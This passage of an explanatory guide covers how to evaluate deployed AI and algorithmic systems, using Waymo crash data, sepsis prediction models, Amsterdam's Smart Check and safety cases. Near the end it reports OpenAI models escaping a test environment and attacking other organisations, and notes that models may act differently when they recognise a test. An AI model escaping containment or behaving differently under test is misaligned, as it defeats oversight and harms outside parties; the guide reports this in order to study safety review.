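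A near miss is a better proxy when evaluators know the steps between it and the harm. Suppose the benefits assistant sometimes retrieves the wrong person's record, and a filter then blocks the answer. The agency finds 40 wrong retrievals in 300,000 conversations. It also plants 300 wrong retrievals as a test, and the filter blocks them all, so by the rule of three it fails at most about 1% of the time. The estimated upper limit on disclosures is then

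40 / 300,000 × 1% ≈ 0.13 in 100,000

well within G3. The calculation assumes that the filter handles real mistakes as well as planted ones. It would be badly wrong if one fault caused both failures, for instance if the database labelled a stranger's record with the claimant's name. The filter would then let it through every time.

### Evidence from older versions

A long clean record usually covers several versions of a system. Waymo combines all its driverless miles because splitting them would make the results less precise, and it assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. Many of those miles are at least recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026.

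Combining data from different versions can still hide a bad one. Suppose an old version of the assistant had 900,000 conversations with no disclosures, and a new one discloses four records in its first 100,000 conversations. The combined rate is 0.4 in 100,000, with an upper bound of 0.92, so G3 appears met even though the new version's own rate is four times the limit.

One compromise is to give old evidence less weight. If the agency counts each old conversation as half a new one, 200,000 clean conversations with the old version count as 100,000, and the new version needs another 200,000 instead of 300,000. No formula gives the right weight, which depends on what the update changed and whether that could affect the harm in question. New wording for greetings barely affects G3, so most of the old evidence should count, but new code for retrieving records affects it directly, so the agency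 should start again from zero. The agency should choose the weight before the new version goes live, because afterwards it may be tempted to count old evidence just because it is reassuring.

### Objections to operators' own studies

The operator usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and independent replication, but they don't consider operators' studies invalid, since outsiders often can't do the work without the operators. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crashes, its miles by location and its benchmark data so others can repeat the calculation. The mileage still comes from Waymo, even in the IIHS study. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to account for the whole 68% reduction.

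Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that the driverless car had no occupants in 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes. Jang examined crashes that injured someone, led to a tow or set off an airbag. People were hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag deployments is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of the benefit.

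Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring the change from today's roads. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The second comparison addresses the advantage of newer vehicles, but neither shows how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

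Some dangers never appear in crash counts. Driverless cars have driven past stopped school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. Either could seriously harm someone without the car touching anything, so evaluators need separate measures for them. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had reservations because Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on country roads or in snow.

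Robotaxis might also put more traffic on the roads, and the effect on risk depends partly on which trips they replace. If a driverless mile has a fifth of the risk of a human-driven one, a robotaxi trip that replaces a human-driven trip adds risk only if it is more than five times as long. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey may add risk however short it is. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased overall, but this isn't the right calculation because it doesn't account for which trips are replaced.

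Independent researchers could settle more of these disputes if every operator had to publish how many miles it drives. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want operators to report miles by month, place and type of operation, with one clearly marked record for each crash. They had to read hundreds of accounts by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

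## Keeping the answer current and acting on a missed goal

A safety record, like any other result, describes a system as it was while the evidence built up. If the benefits assistant met G1 between January and March, whether it still does in October depends on what has changed since.

### How a true finding goes out of date

One cause of drift is a change in the inputs. For example, claimants start asking about a new benefit, or the government changes a rule in April and answers that were right in March become wrong. Users also adapt. Claimants may learn which wording gets them the answer they want, and caseworkers who have seen a hundred well-completed forms may stop checking them.

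The makers may update the model or rewrite its prompt, and if another company hosts the model, it may change without the agency noticing. The workplace can change too. Suppose the assistant saves three days because forms arrive complete and caseworkers don't have to write to claimants for missing documents. If the agency later collects those documents automatically, the saving disappears, even though the assistant's answers haven't changed.

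The hardest change to detect is one that the system itself causes, when its use alters the data by which evaluators judge it.

### When successful warnings look like false alarms

Suppose a hospital has a tool that warns doctors when a patient is likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The hospital first runs it on 1,000 patients without showing anyone the warnings. It then shows doctors the warnings for 1,000 similar patients. The doctors treat every patient the tool warns about, which prevents three-quarters of the shocks in that group.

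| | Doctors don't see the warnings | Doctors act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who go into shock | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without a warning who go into shock | 10 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of shocks the tool warned about | 80% | 50% |
| Total shocks | 50 | 20 |

The tool has prevented 30 shocks, but it seems to have got much worse on the usual measures. If treatment had prevented every shock in the warned group, every warning would have looked false. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues call such a model a "victim of its own success" in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). A hospital that trusted the figures might switch the tool off. Retraining it on the new records could be just as harmful, because it would learn that patients like these rarely go into shock and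 might stop warning about them.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest cluster-randomised trials that compare how many patients come to harm in wards or hospitals with and without the tool, but these can take years. A quicker check is to record how often doctors act on the warnings. If they usually act on them, a fall in apparent accuracy may well be a sign of success.

Evaluators could also look only at patients whom the tool warned about but doctors didn't treat. However, most of these patients go untreated because they look well, so few will go into shock. Evaluators can correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. The correction depends on the right weights, but *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which uses a sepsis warning system as its example, cautions that evaluators are unlikely to know them exactly.

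Feedback can also make a bad model look good. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. These patients go without it and die, which seems to confirm the prediction. When the developers retrain the model on the new deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

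### The Epic sepsis model

An evaluation's result also depends on where evaluators measure and what they count. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*,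 a 2026 review.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little use to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so may learn nothing new from a warning based on the order. These faults were there from the start, so it isn't clear that drift caused the poor result in Michigan. Results at other hospitals varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 in the outside validations listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level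 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, while the old version ran silently alongside.

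| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct warnings, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most patients it warned about still didn't develop sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to warn about every patient who scored 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its threshold at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

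The 60% figure is also generous, because a case counts as caught if the patient's score crossed the threshold at any point before sepsis began. If each score is judged on whether it correctly predicts sepsis in the next 12 hours, the model's sensitivity in Michigan falls to 22%. Depending on the site, staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within that time.

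Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to consider feedback, because their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If warnings prompt more of these orders, more patients meet the definition and the model looks more accurate than it is. The sites recorded sepsis about as often as before the switch, which makes a large distortion unlikely. The study doesn't show whether the new version saves lives, and it covers only the period immediately after each site adopted that version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

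### Setting an alarm

Many organisations have no procedure for noticing that a result has gone out of date. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. A basic plan needs five things:

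| Element | For G1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% of answers materially wrong |
| Sampling interval | 1,000 randomly chosen answers every week |
| Alarm limit | More than 3.3% wrong in a week, or more than 2.7% over four weeks |
| Owner | A named manager who doesn't work for the assistant's makers |
| Response | Within two days, read the wrong answers, list recent changes and grade 2,000 more answers |

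The limits come from a method that factories use to monitor their products. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the rate in a weekly sample will still move up and down by chance. The standard error measures how much. A common choice is to raise the alarm only when the sample is more than three standard errors above the baseline:

2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 3.3%

With this limit, chance alone sets off the alarm about once in eight years. But if the true rate rises to 3%, a weekly sample has only about a one in four chance of exceeding the limit, so the rise will usually pass unnoticed that week. Pooling four weeks gives 4,000 answers and a lower limit:

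2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 4,000) ≈ 2.7%

If the error rate rises to 3%, the pooled results from four weeks have about a 90% chance of exceeding this limit. Checking the same four weeks separately would catch the rise only about two-thirds of the time. But pooling delays detection, and because the assistant gives about 23,000 answers a week, claimants would receive more than 900 additional wrong answers over the four weeks. The agency should use both limits, because the weekly one will catch a sudden jump to 6% almost immediately.

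It could instead lower the weekly limit to two standard errors, or about 2.9%. Each week's results would then have about a 60% chance of revealing a rise to 3%, but staff would have to investigate nearly two false alarms a year. That seems reasonable if an investigation takes a day, but not if every alarm shuts down the assistant.

The overall error rate can stay under the limit while the rate on one topic rises sharply. Suppose a rule change affects 5% of questions, and the error rate on those rises from 2% to 20%. The overall rate becomes 2.9%, which usually won't trigger the weekly alarm. Since the agency knows when rules change, it can grade 200 answers on the affected benefit that week. It would find about 40 errors, compared with about 4 at the old rate.

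The grader's marking can also change over time, particularly if the grader is an AI model that its developer updates. To check for this, the agency can have the grader re-mark the same few hundred old answers every week, using answers that caseworkers have already labelled. If those marks change, a rise in the assistant's measured error rate may come from the grader rather than the assistant.

Monitoring the inputs, such as the mix of topics people ask about, takes less work because nobody has to judge any answers. But Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that this can miss changes that matter, while checking outcomes requires true labels that may be unavailable. Rao and colleagues also list the choice of sampling interval among the field's open questions.

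An alarm of this kind works for G1 because giving an answer doesn't change whether the answer was right. It would be misleading for the septic shock tool, where the share of correct warnings fell from 40% to 10% because doctors acted on the warnings. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) notes that most work applying these factory methods to AI assumes that the algorithm doesn't affect its surroundings. The hospital should instead monitor the number of shocks, using some wards as a comparison.

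### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers.

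The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, published results for the first model that show how much the verdict on bias depends on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
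| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the measure in the first row, which the city chose, and 70% more likely on the second. On the third, Dutch applicants fared worse. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, no adjustment can make all such measures equal across the groups at once.

The city corrected the bias by reweighting the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the rest it did the opposite. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't checked for bias against parents. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns of this sort of side effect. In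 its simulations, the harm from reweighting fell mostly on small groups with a higher rate of the outcome the model predicts, and it didn't show up in overall accuracy or in measures of equal treatment. The paper advises checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents the findings of a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the first model's bias.

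The city's documents are more favourable. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, says that the model judged applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but those claims rest on tests done before the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

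The pilot's design may explain part of this conflict. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. According to the joint investigation, a person reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking the applications the model flagged, which would reveal false alarms but not which applications caseworkers would have picked. If that is what happened, anyone comparing the model with caseworkers had to use older figures. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its data and code. But the city ran the calculations on private records and couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

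The bias result may also be inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is 22% more women than men, but the 95% interval runs from 7% fewer to 62% more. The actual counts could make the result more or less conclusive. Either way, 1,600 applications were too few to rule out moderate bias.

The extra investigations are easier to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse concludes that the model's threshold for flagging someone was too low, which the city could easily have fixed.

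In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible alderman, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. If the journalists' figures are right, stopping was justified whether or not the model was biased, because the model led to more investigations and was no better at choosing them. But the city went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

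### Finding the fault and choosing a response

After a miss, the makers can repair the system, restrict what it does, roll it back to an earlier version, withdraw it, or revise the goal openly. The right choice depends on whether the fault lies in the specification, the assumptions about the world or the use. For the benefits assistant, evaluators can read a sample of the failures and follow each one from the answer to the claim:

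| What evaluators find | Where the fault lies | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contradict the rulebook, starting with last week's update | Specification not met | Roll back, then repair |
| Answers match a rulebook that is out of date | Assumption about the rulebook | Restrict the affected topics until staff update it |
| Answers are right, but claimants misread them | Assumption about claimants | Rewrite how the assistant presents them |
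| Claimants send complete forms, but claims are no faster | Assumption about the office | Deal with the backlog, or stop paying to expand the assistant |
| Many people ask about disputes with landlords | Use | Refer them elsewhere, or adopt a new goal and test it |

Sometimes the specification is flawed. If it only requires a model to predict billing codes accurately, the model can meet it and still be of little help to a doctor. Smart Check's threshold was based on the false assumption that live applications would resemble past investigations.

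Rolling back an update is usually the quickest way to limit harm, as when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o. But it works only if the update caused the problem and the old version still runs. If the benefit rules have changed, the old version will be wrong too.

A restriction has to block the route by which the harm occurs. Limiting the share of people exposed does not meet this requirement, according to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for turning test results into decisions about deployed systems. If the assistant discloses strangers' records, offering it to only 10% of claimants reduces the number of victims but leaves the fault in place, while cutting off its access to records removes the danger.

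Fixing a system won't answer objections to its goal. In March 2022 Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, called for an end to Smart Check. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. A more accurate model would not have answered that objection, so the city would have had to defend the goal publicly or change it.

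### Agreeing beforehand when to stop

The agency should write its stopping rules before launch, because by the time a bad result arrives, people have spent money and staked their reputations on the system. A team can nearly always argue that a few more months would fix the problem, and sometimes the team will be right. Without a rule, the decision whether to stop may depend on who argues best or how the news would look. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found a pilot with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify.

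A good system must be able to pass the rule. Amsterdam's condition was to prevent discrimination with certainty, which no pilot could have shown. Under a usable version, the city might stop if the evidence shows that any main group is at least 20% more likely than another to be wrongly flagged. It would extend the pilot, up to a fixed date, if the uncertainty interval for that difference still includes both 20% and zero.

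If the agency withdraws the assistant at the first failed test, it will probably do so even when the assistant meets its goal. With weekly tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a mistaken withdrawal within six months is 74%. The agency should therefore respond to an alarm by grading more answers. If it grades 2,000 more and finds 3% wrong, the interval runs from about 2.25% to 3.75%, and it can restrict the assistant with some confidence that G1 has been missed.

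For severe harms, the agency should act before investigating. It could suspend the assistant's access to records after any disclosure, even though a single disclosure doesn't show that the assistant missed G3. The suspension would inconvenience claimants for a few days, but a continuing leak could expose hundreds of people.

The rule should also name who decides and what will replace the system. For serious harms, Srivastava would bar the people who own or evaluate a system from authorising its use. The agency should measure the replacement the same way it measures the assistant. If the telephone line gives wrong advice 5% of the time, withdrawing an assistant with a 3% error rate would leave claimants worse off, even though the assistant missed its goal.

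### Evidence with an expiry date

A weekly chart suits a measure that the agency can repeat cheaply. It can't repeat a six-month trial of G2 every week, so it needs another way to decide how long to rely on the result. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence a date for review and, where needed, an expiry date. The record also lists the exact configuration that evaluators tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data, and says how heavily the evidence depends on each part. When somebody changes a part, a table of defaults gives the effect on the evidence:

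| How heavily the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

When evidence is marked "review", a person has to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission to run the system until a set deadline, but it can't support expanding that permission. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider that decision. The authorisation can't last longer than the evidence it depends on.

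For the benefits assistant, evidence about G1 depends critically on the model, so a major model update makes it invalid. The agency would have to measure the error rate again before saying the assistant meets G1. Tests of the filter that blocks strangers' records may depend only slightly on the model, in which case a review would be enough. Fixing a typo in the prompt is a patch, and someone would only need to confirm that the G1 result still stands. If new benefit rules start every April, the evidence for G1 should expire at the end of March even if the assistant hasn't changed.

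This is more practical than repeating every test after every change, which would be so expensive that makers might put off fixing known faults. It also makes people write down what a result depends on while they still remember. But the table is only as reliable as those lists. If nobody realises that the filter relies on how the model formats names, a model update could break the filter and the record would show that only a review was needed. The agency also can't list changes it doesn't know about, so it could ask a hosted model the same few hundred questions every week and investigate if the answers suddenly look different.

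Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions, and calls the entries in the table illustrative. The method also doesn't account for small changes that add up. Ten patches that each raise the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point would take the assistant from 2% to 3%, and no single patch would trigger a retest. Srivastava advises organisations to set their own cumulative limit. The agency might measure G1 again after every fifth patch or every six months, whichever comes first.

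## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Up-to-date evidence can still be too weak to act on. After some months of live use, the agency has an error rate for G1, a comparison for G2 and a count of disclosures for G3. Someone then has to decide whether these findings justify keeping the benefits assistant as it is, expanding it or cutting off its access to records.

### Five questions to ask about a finding

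| Question | A finding that fails |
|---|---|
| Does it address the stated goal? | Claimants rate the assistant highly, and the makers offer this as evidence for G2 |
| Does it cover the people and conditions in the claim? | The sample contains only answers in English, but the claim is about everyone |
| Could it have come out against the system? | Evaluators read 1,000 conversations and found no disclosures |
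| Is the uncertainty small enough for the decision? | The error rate is somewhere between 0.8% and 3.1%, and the limit is 2% |
| Could someone with a reason to doubt it check it? | The makers publish an error rate but not the answers or the grading guidelines |

The 1,000 clean conversations fail the third question because disclosures are so rare that evaluators would almost certainly have found none whether or not the assistant met G3. OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update had a similar flaw because none of them measured sycophancy.

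Outside checks matter because makers can build a product to pass a test. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers outside the company helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road.

A finding has to pass on every question, because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. The later AI Consult trial measured the right outcome and randomised its clinicians, but its interval was too wide to show whether fewer treatments failed.

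### What each mistake would cost

How much uncertainty the agency can accept depends on what it could lose by deciding wrongly. With G1, it could either fail to restrict a bad assistant or restrict a good one.

To price the first mistake, the agency can use a formula from Srivastava, who splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure harms someone × average severity of the harm

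Suppose a quarter of wrong answers lead a claimant to lose something, and the average loss is $400. A wrong answer then costs claimants $100 on average. If the error rate is 3%, claimants will receive 3,000 more wrong answers in the next three months than the limit allows, and lose $300,000 as a result. Restricting an assistant that meets G1 would cost the agency $100,000 in extra telephone staff over the same period.

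If p is the probability that the error rate is 3%, leaving the assistant alone is cheaper when

p × 300,000 < (1 − p) × 100,000

p < 100,000 / 400,000 = 25%

The agency can therefore leave the assistant as it is on evidence much weaker than the usual 95% standard, but for G3 it needs far stronger evidence. If cutting off access to records would cause $20,000 of inconvenience and a serious breach would cost $2 million, the agency should cut off access unless the probability of a breach is below about 1%.

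The value of p depends partly on what the agency knew before the test, so a confidence interval alone does not supply it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true error rate must be either 1.5% or 3%. Finding 8 errors in 500 answers is about 7.4 times as likely at 1.5% as at 3%. If the agency had considered the two rates equally likely, the chance that the true rate is 3% falls to 12%, and the agency should leave the assistant alone. If the agency had been 80% sure the rate was 3% because the last few versions were all poor, the chance falls only to 35%, and the agency should restrict the assistant.

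The same calculation also limits how much more evidence could be worth. At 12%, leaving the assistant unchanged has an expected cost of about $36,000, so even a study that removed all doubt would be worth no more than that.

The answer also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose the assistant's makers would lose the same $100,000 from a restriction but would pay only $30,000 in compensation for the extra wrong answers. Even honest makers, if they counted only their own money, would leave the assistant alone with a nearly 77% chance that it was bad.

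Some harms don't belong in this calculation. Srivastava doesn't put prices on non-monetary harms to add them up, and would not let an organisation override a categorical prohibition for business benefit. If the assistant might reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the agency may prefer to prohibit this outright rather than rely on an invented $2 million estimate of the harm.

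### Joining the findings into one argument

Engineers have a standard way of arguing that a system is acceptable, called a safety case. It states a claim, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the known objections. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, carmaking, healthcare and other industries have since adopted it.

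The benefits assistant's might look like this:

| | G1 (accuracy) | G2 (faster claims) | G3 (no disclosure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of answers are materially wrong | Claims settle at least three days sooner on average | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations disclose someone else's records |
| Evidence | Caseworkers found 36 wrong answers among 2,000 (1.8%, interval 1.2% to 2.4%) | Claims settled 5 days sooner for 1,600 people offered the assistant than for 1,600 others (interval 3.6 to 6.4) | Monitoring that catches 60% of disclosures found none in 120,000 conversations |
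| Reasoning | The answers were a random sample of all answers | Random assignment makes other causes unlikely | The conversations count as 72,000, so the rate could be as high as 3 / 72,000, or about 4 in 100,000 |
| Known objection | Caseworkers may overlook errors about rare benefits | Complete forms may have pushed other people's claims down the queue | One database fault could disclose many records at once |
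| Verdict | Undecided | Supported | Unsupported |

The agency needs to answer the objection before it can decide whether the assistant met G2. It could do so by showing, for example, that people without the assistant waited no longer than claimants at offices where nobody had it.

Published templates sometimes leave out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise one that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. If the agency did the same for G3, "no disclosures in 120,000 conversations" would look like a success. "Unsupported" means that nobody has yet shown that the assistant leaks rarely enough, not that it leaks.

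A single overall score can hide differences that should affect the agency's decision. If a supported goal earns one point, an undecided one half a point and an unsupported one nothing, the assistant scores 50%. It would also score 50% if G3 were supported and G2 unsupported, but the agency should respond differently. With the actual results, the agency should cut off access to records and could reasonably pay to expand the rest of the service. With the alternative results, it could leave the records connected but should not pay for expansion. Weighting the goals doesn't solve this, because processing one person's claim faster doesn't make up for leaking another person's records. For this reason, Srivastava's method has no composite score. It also never treats an unresolved claim as safe.

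The agency may also need more evidence to say publicly whether the assistant meets G1 than to decide what to do about it. If the true error rate is 1.8%, caseworkers would have to grade about 17,000 answers before the whole interval fell below 2%. If the cost calculation already favours leaving the assistant alone, the agency can do that and say publicly that it doesn't know whether the assistant meets G1.

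G3 is harder to assess because live use produces no further evidence about disclosures once the agency cuts off access to records. Evaluators can continue testing with made-up records, planted retrieval mistakes and people hired to attack the assistant, then reconnect the real records when the evidence from these tests is strong enough.

### OpenAI's use of safety cases

AI companies have adopted the method for much larger dangers than a wrong answer about housing benefit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to help build a field of outside reviewers and to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases for the most capable models. According to Feakins and colleagues, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

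OpenAI went further in September 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment that summer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the new abilities that emerge as models grow make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

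*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure in more detail. A team writes the case for its training run, covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the contents. If somebody finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing every affected run.

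In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. A report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the reviews assess the safeguards as well as the model, and that outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short.

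These documents are about models that might escape control or help attackers. A model could pass every review and still flatter its users, unless someone wrote a claim about flattery and gathered evidence for it.

### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. In most AI versions, developers argue only at the end that the finished model is safe to release, because they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to worry about. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are only one step in that work. A case written at the end can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms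 what the company already wanted to do. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this because they apply during training, but that is still late to start thinking about design.

Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". This is plausible because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice the reasons why it is. The compulsory dissent is a sensible remedy, and would take perhaps two days of one caseworker's time at the benefits agency.

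Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that favours slowing AI development, makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He criticises a proposal that would require a company to halt development if third-party auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure, and that companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. He also worries about the opposite error, a pause so long that it delays AI's benefits or lets an adversary get ahead.

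The objection is strong for those models because evaluators have no sample of catastrophes to count, and because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It is much weaker for G1, because a critic who thinks the caseworkers were lenient can draw another 2,000 answers and count again.

Commercial pressure is a real concern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models escaped and attacked other organisations, warning that it was not securing them well enough. The executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Under the September guidelines, an employee in that position could write the dissent,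 but only a senior leader could veto the run.

### Who should judge

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by how much of the system they can see. Internal teams have white-box access, so they can see everything, including the training data. Trusted third parties usually have grey-box access, such as documents and controlled tests, and regulators have that or more. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only enter inputs and see the outputs. The table applies this to the benefits assistant, assuming the agency bought it from a company, and adds what each judge stands to gain.

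| Judge | Usual access | Interest in the result | Best placed to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything about the system | Wants to sell it | How often a known failure occurs |
| Customer (the agency) | Its own claims data and perhaps the conversations | Wants value for money, but may not want to admit a bad purchase | Whether claims settle faster |
| Paid auditor | Documents and controlled tests | Wants to be hired again | Whether the developer did what it says it did |
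| Independent researcher | The public website | Gains attention by finding faults | Whether a particular failure can happen |
| Regulator | Documents and logs, sometimes more | Answers to politicians, and may lack specialists | Whether the developer obeyed the law |

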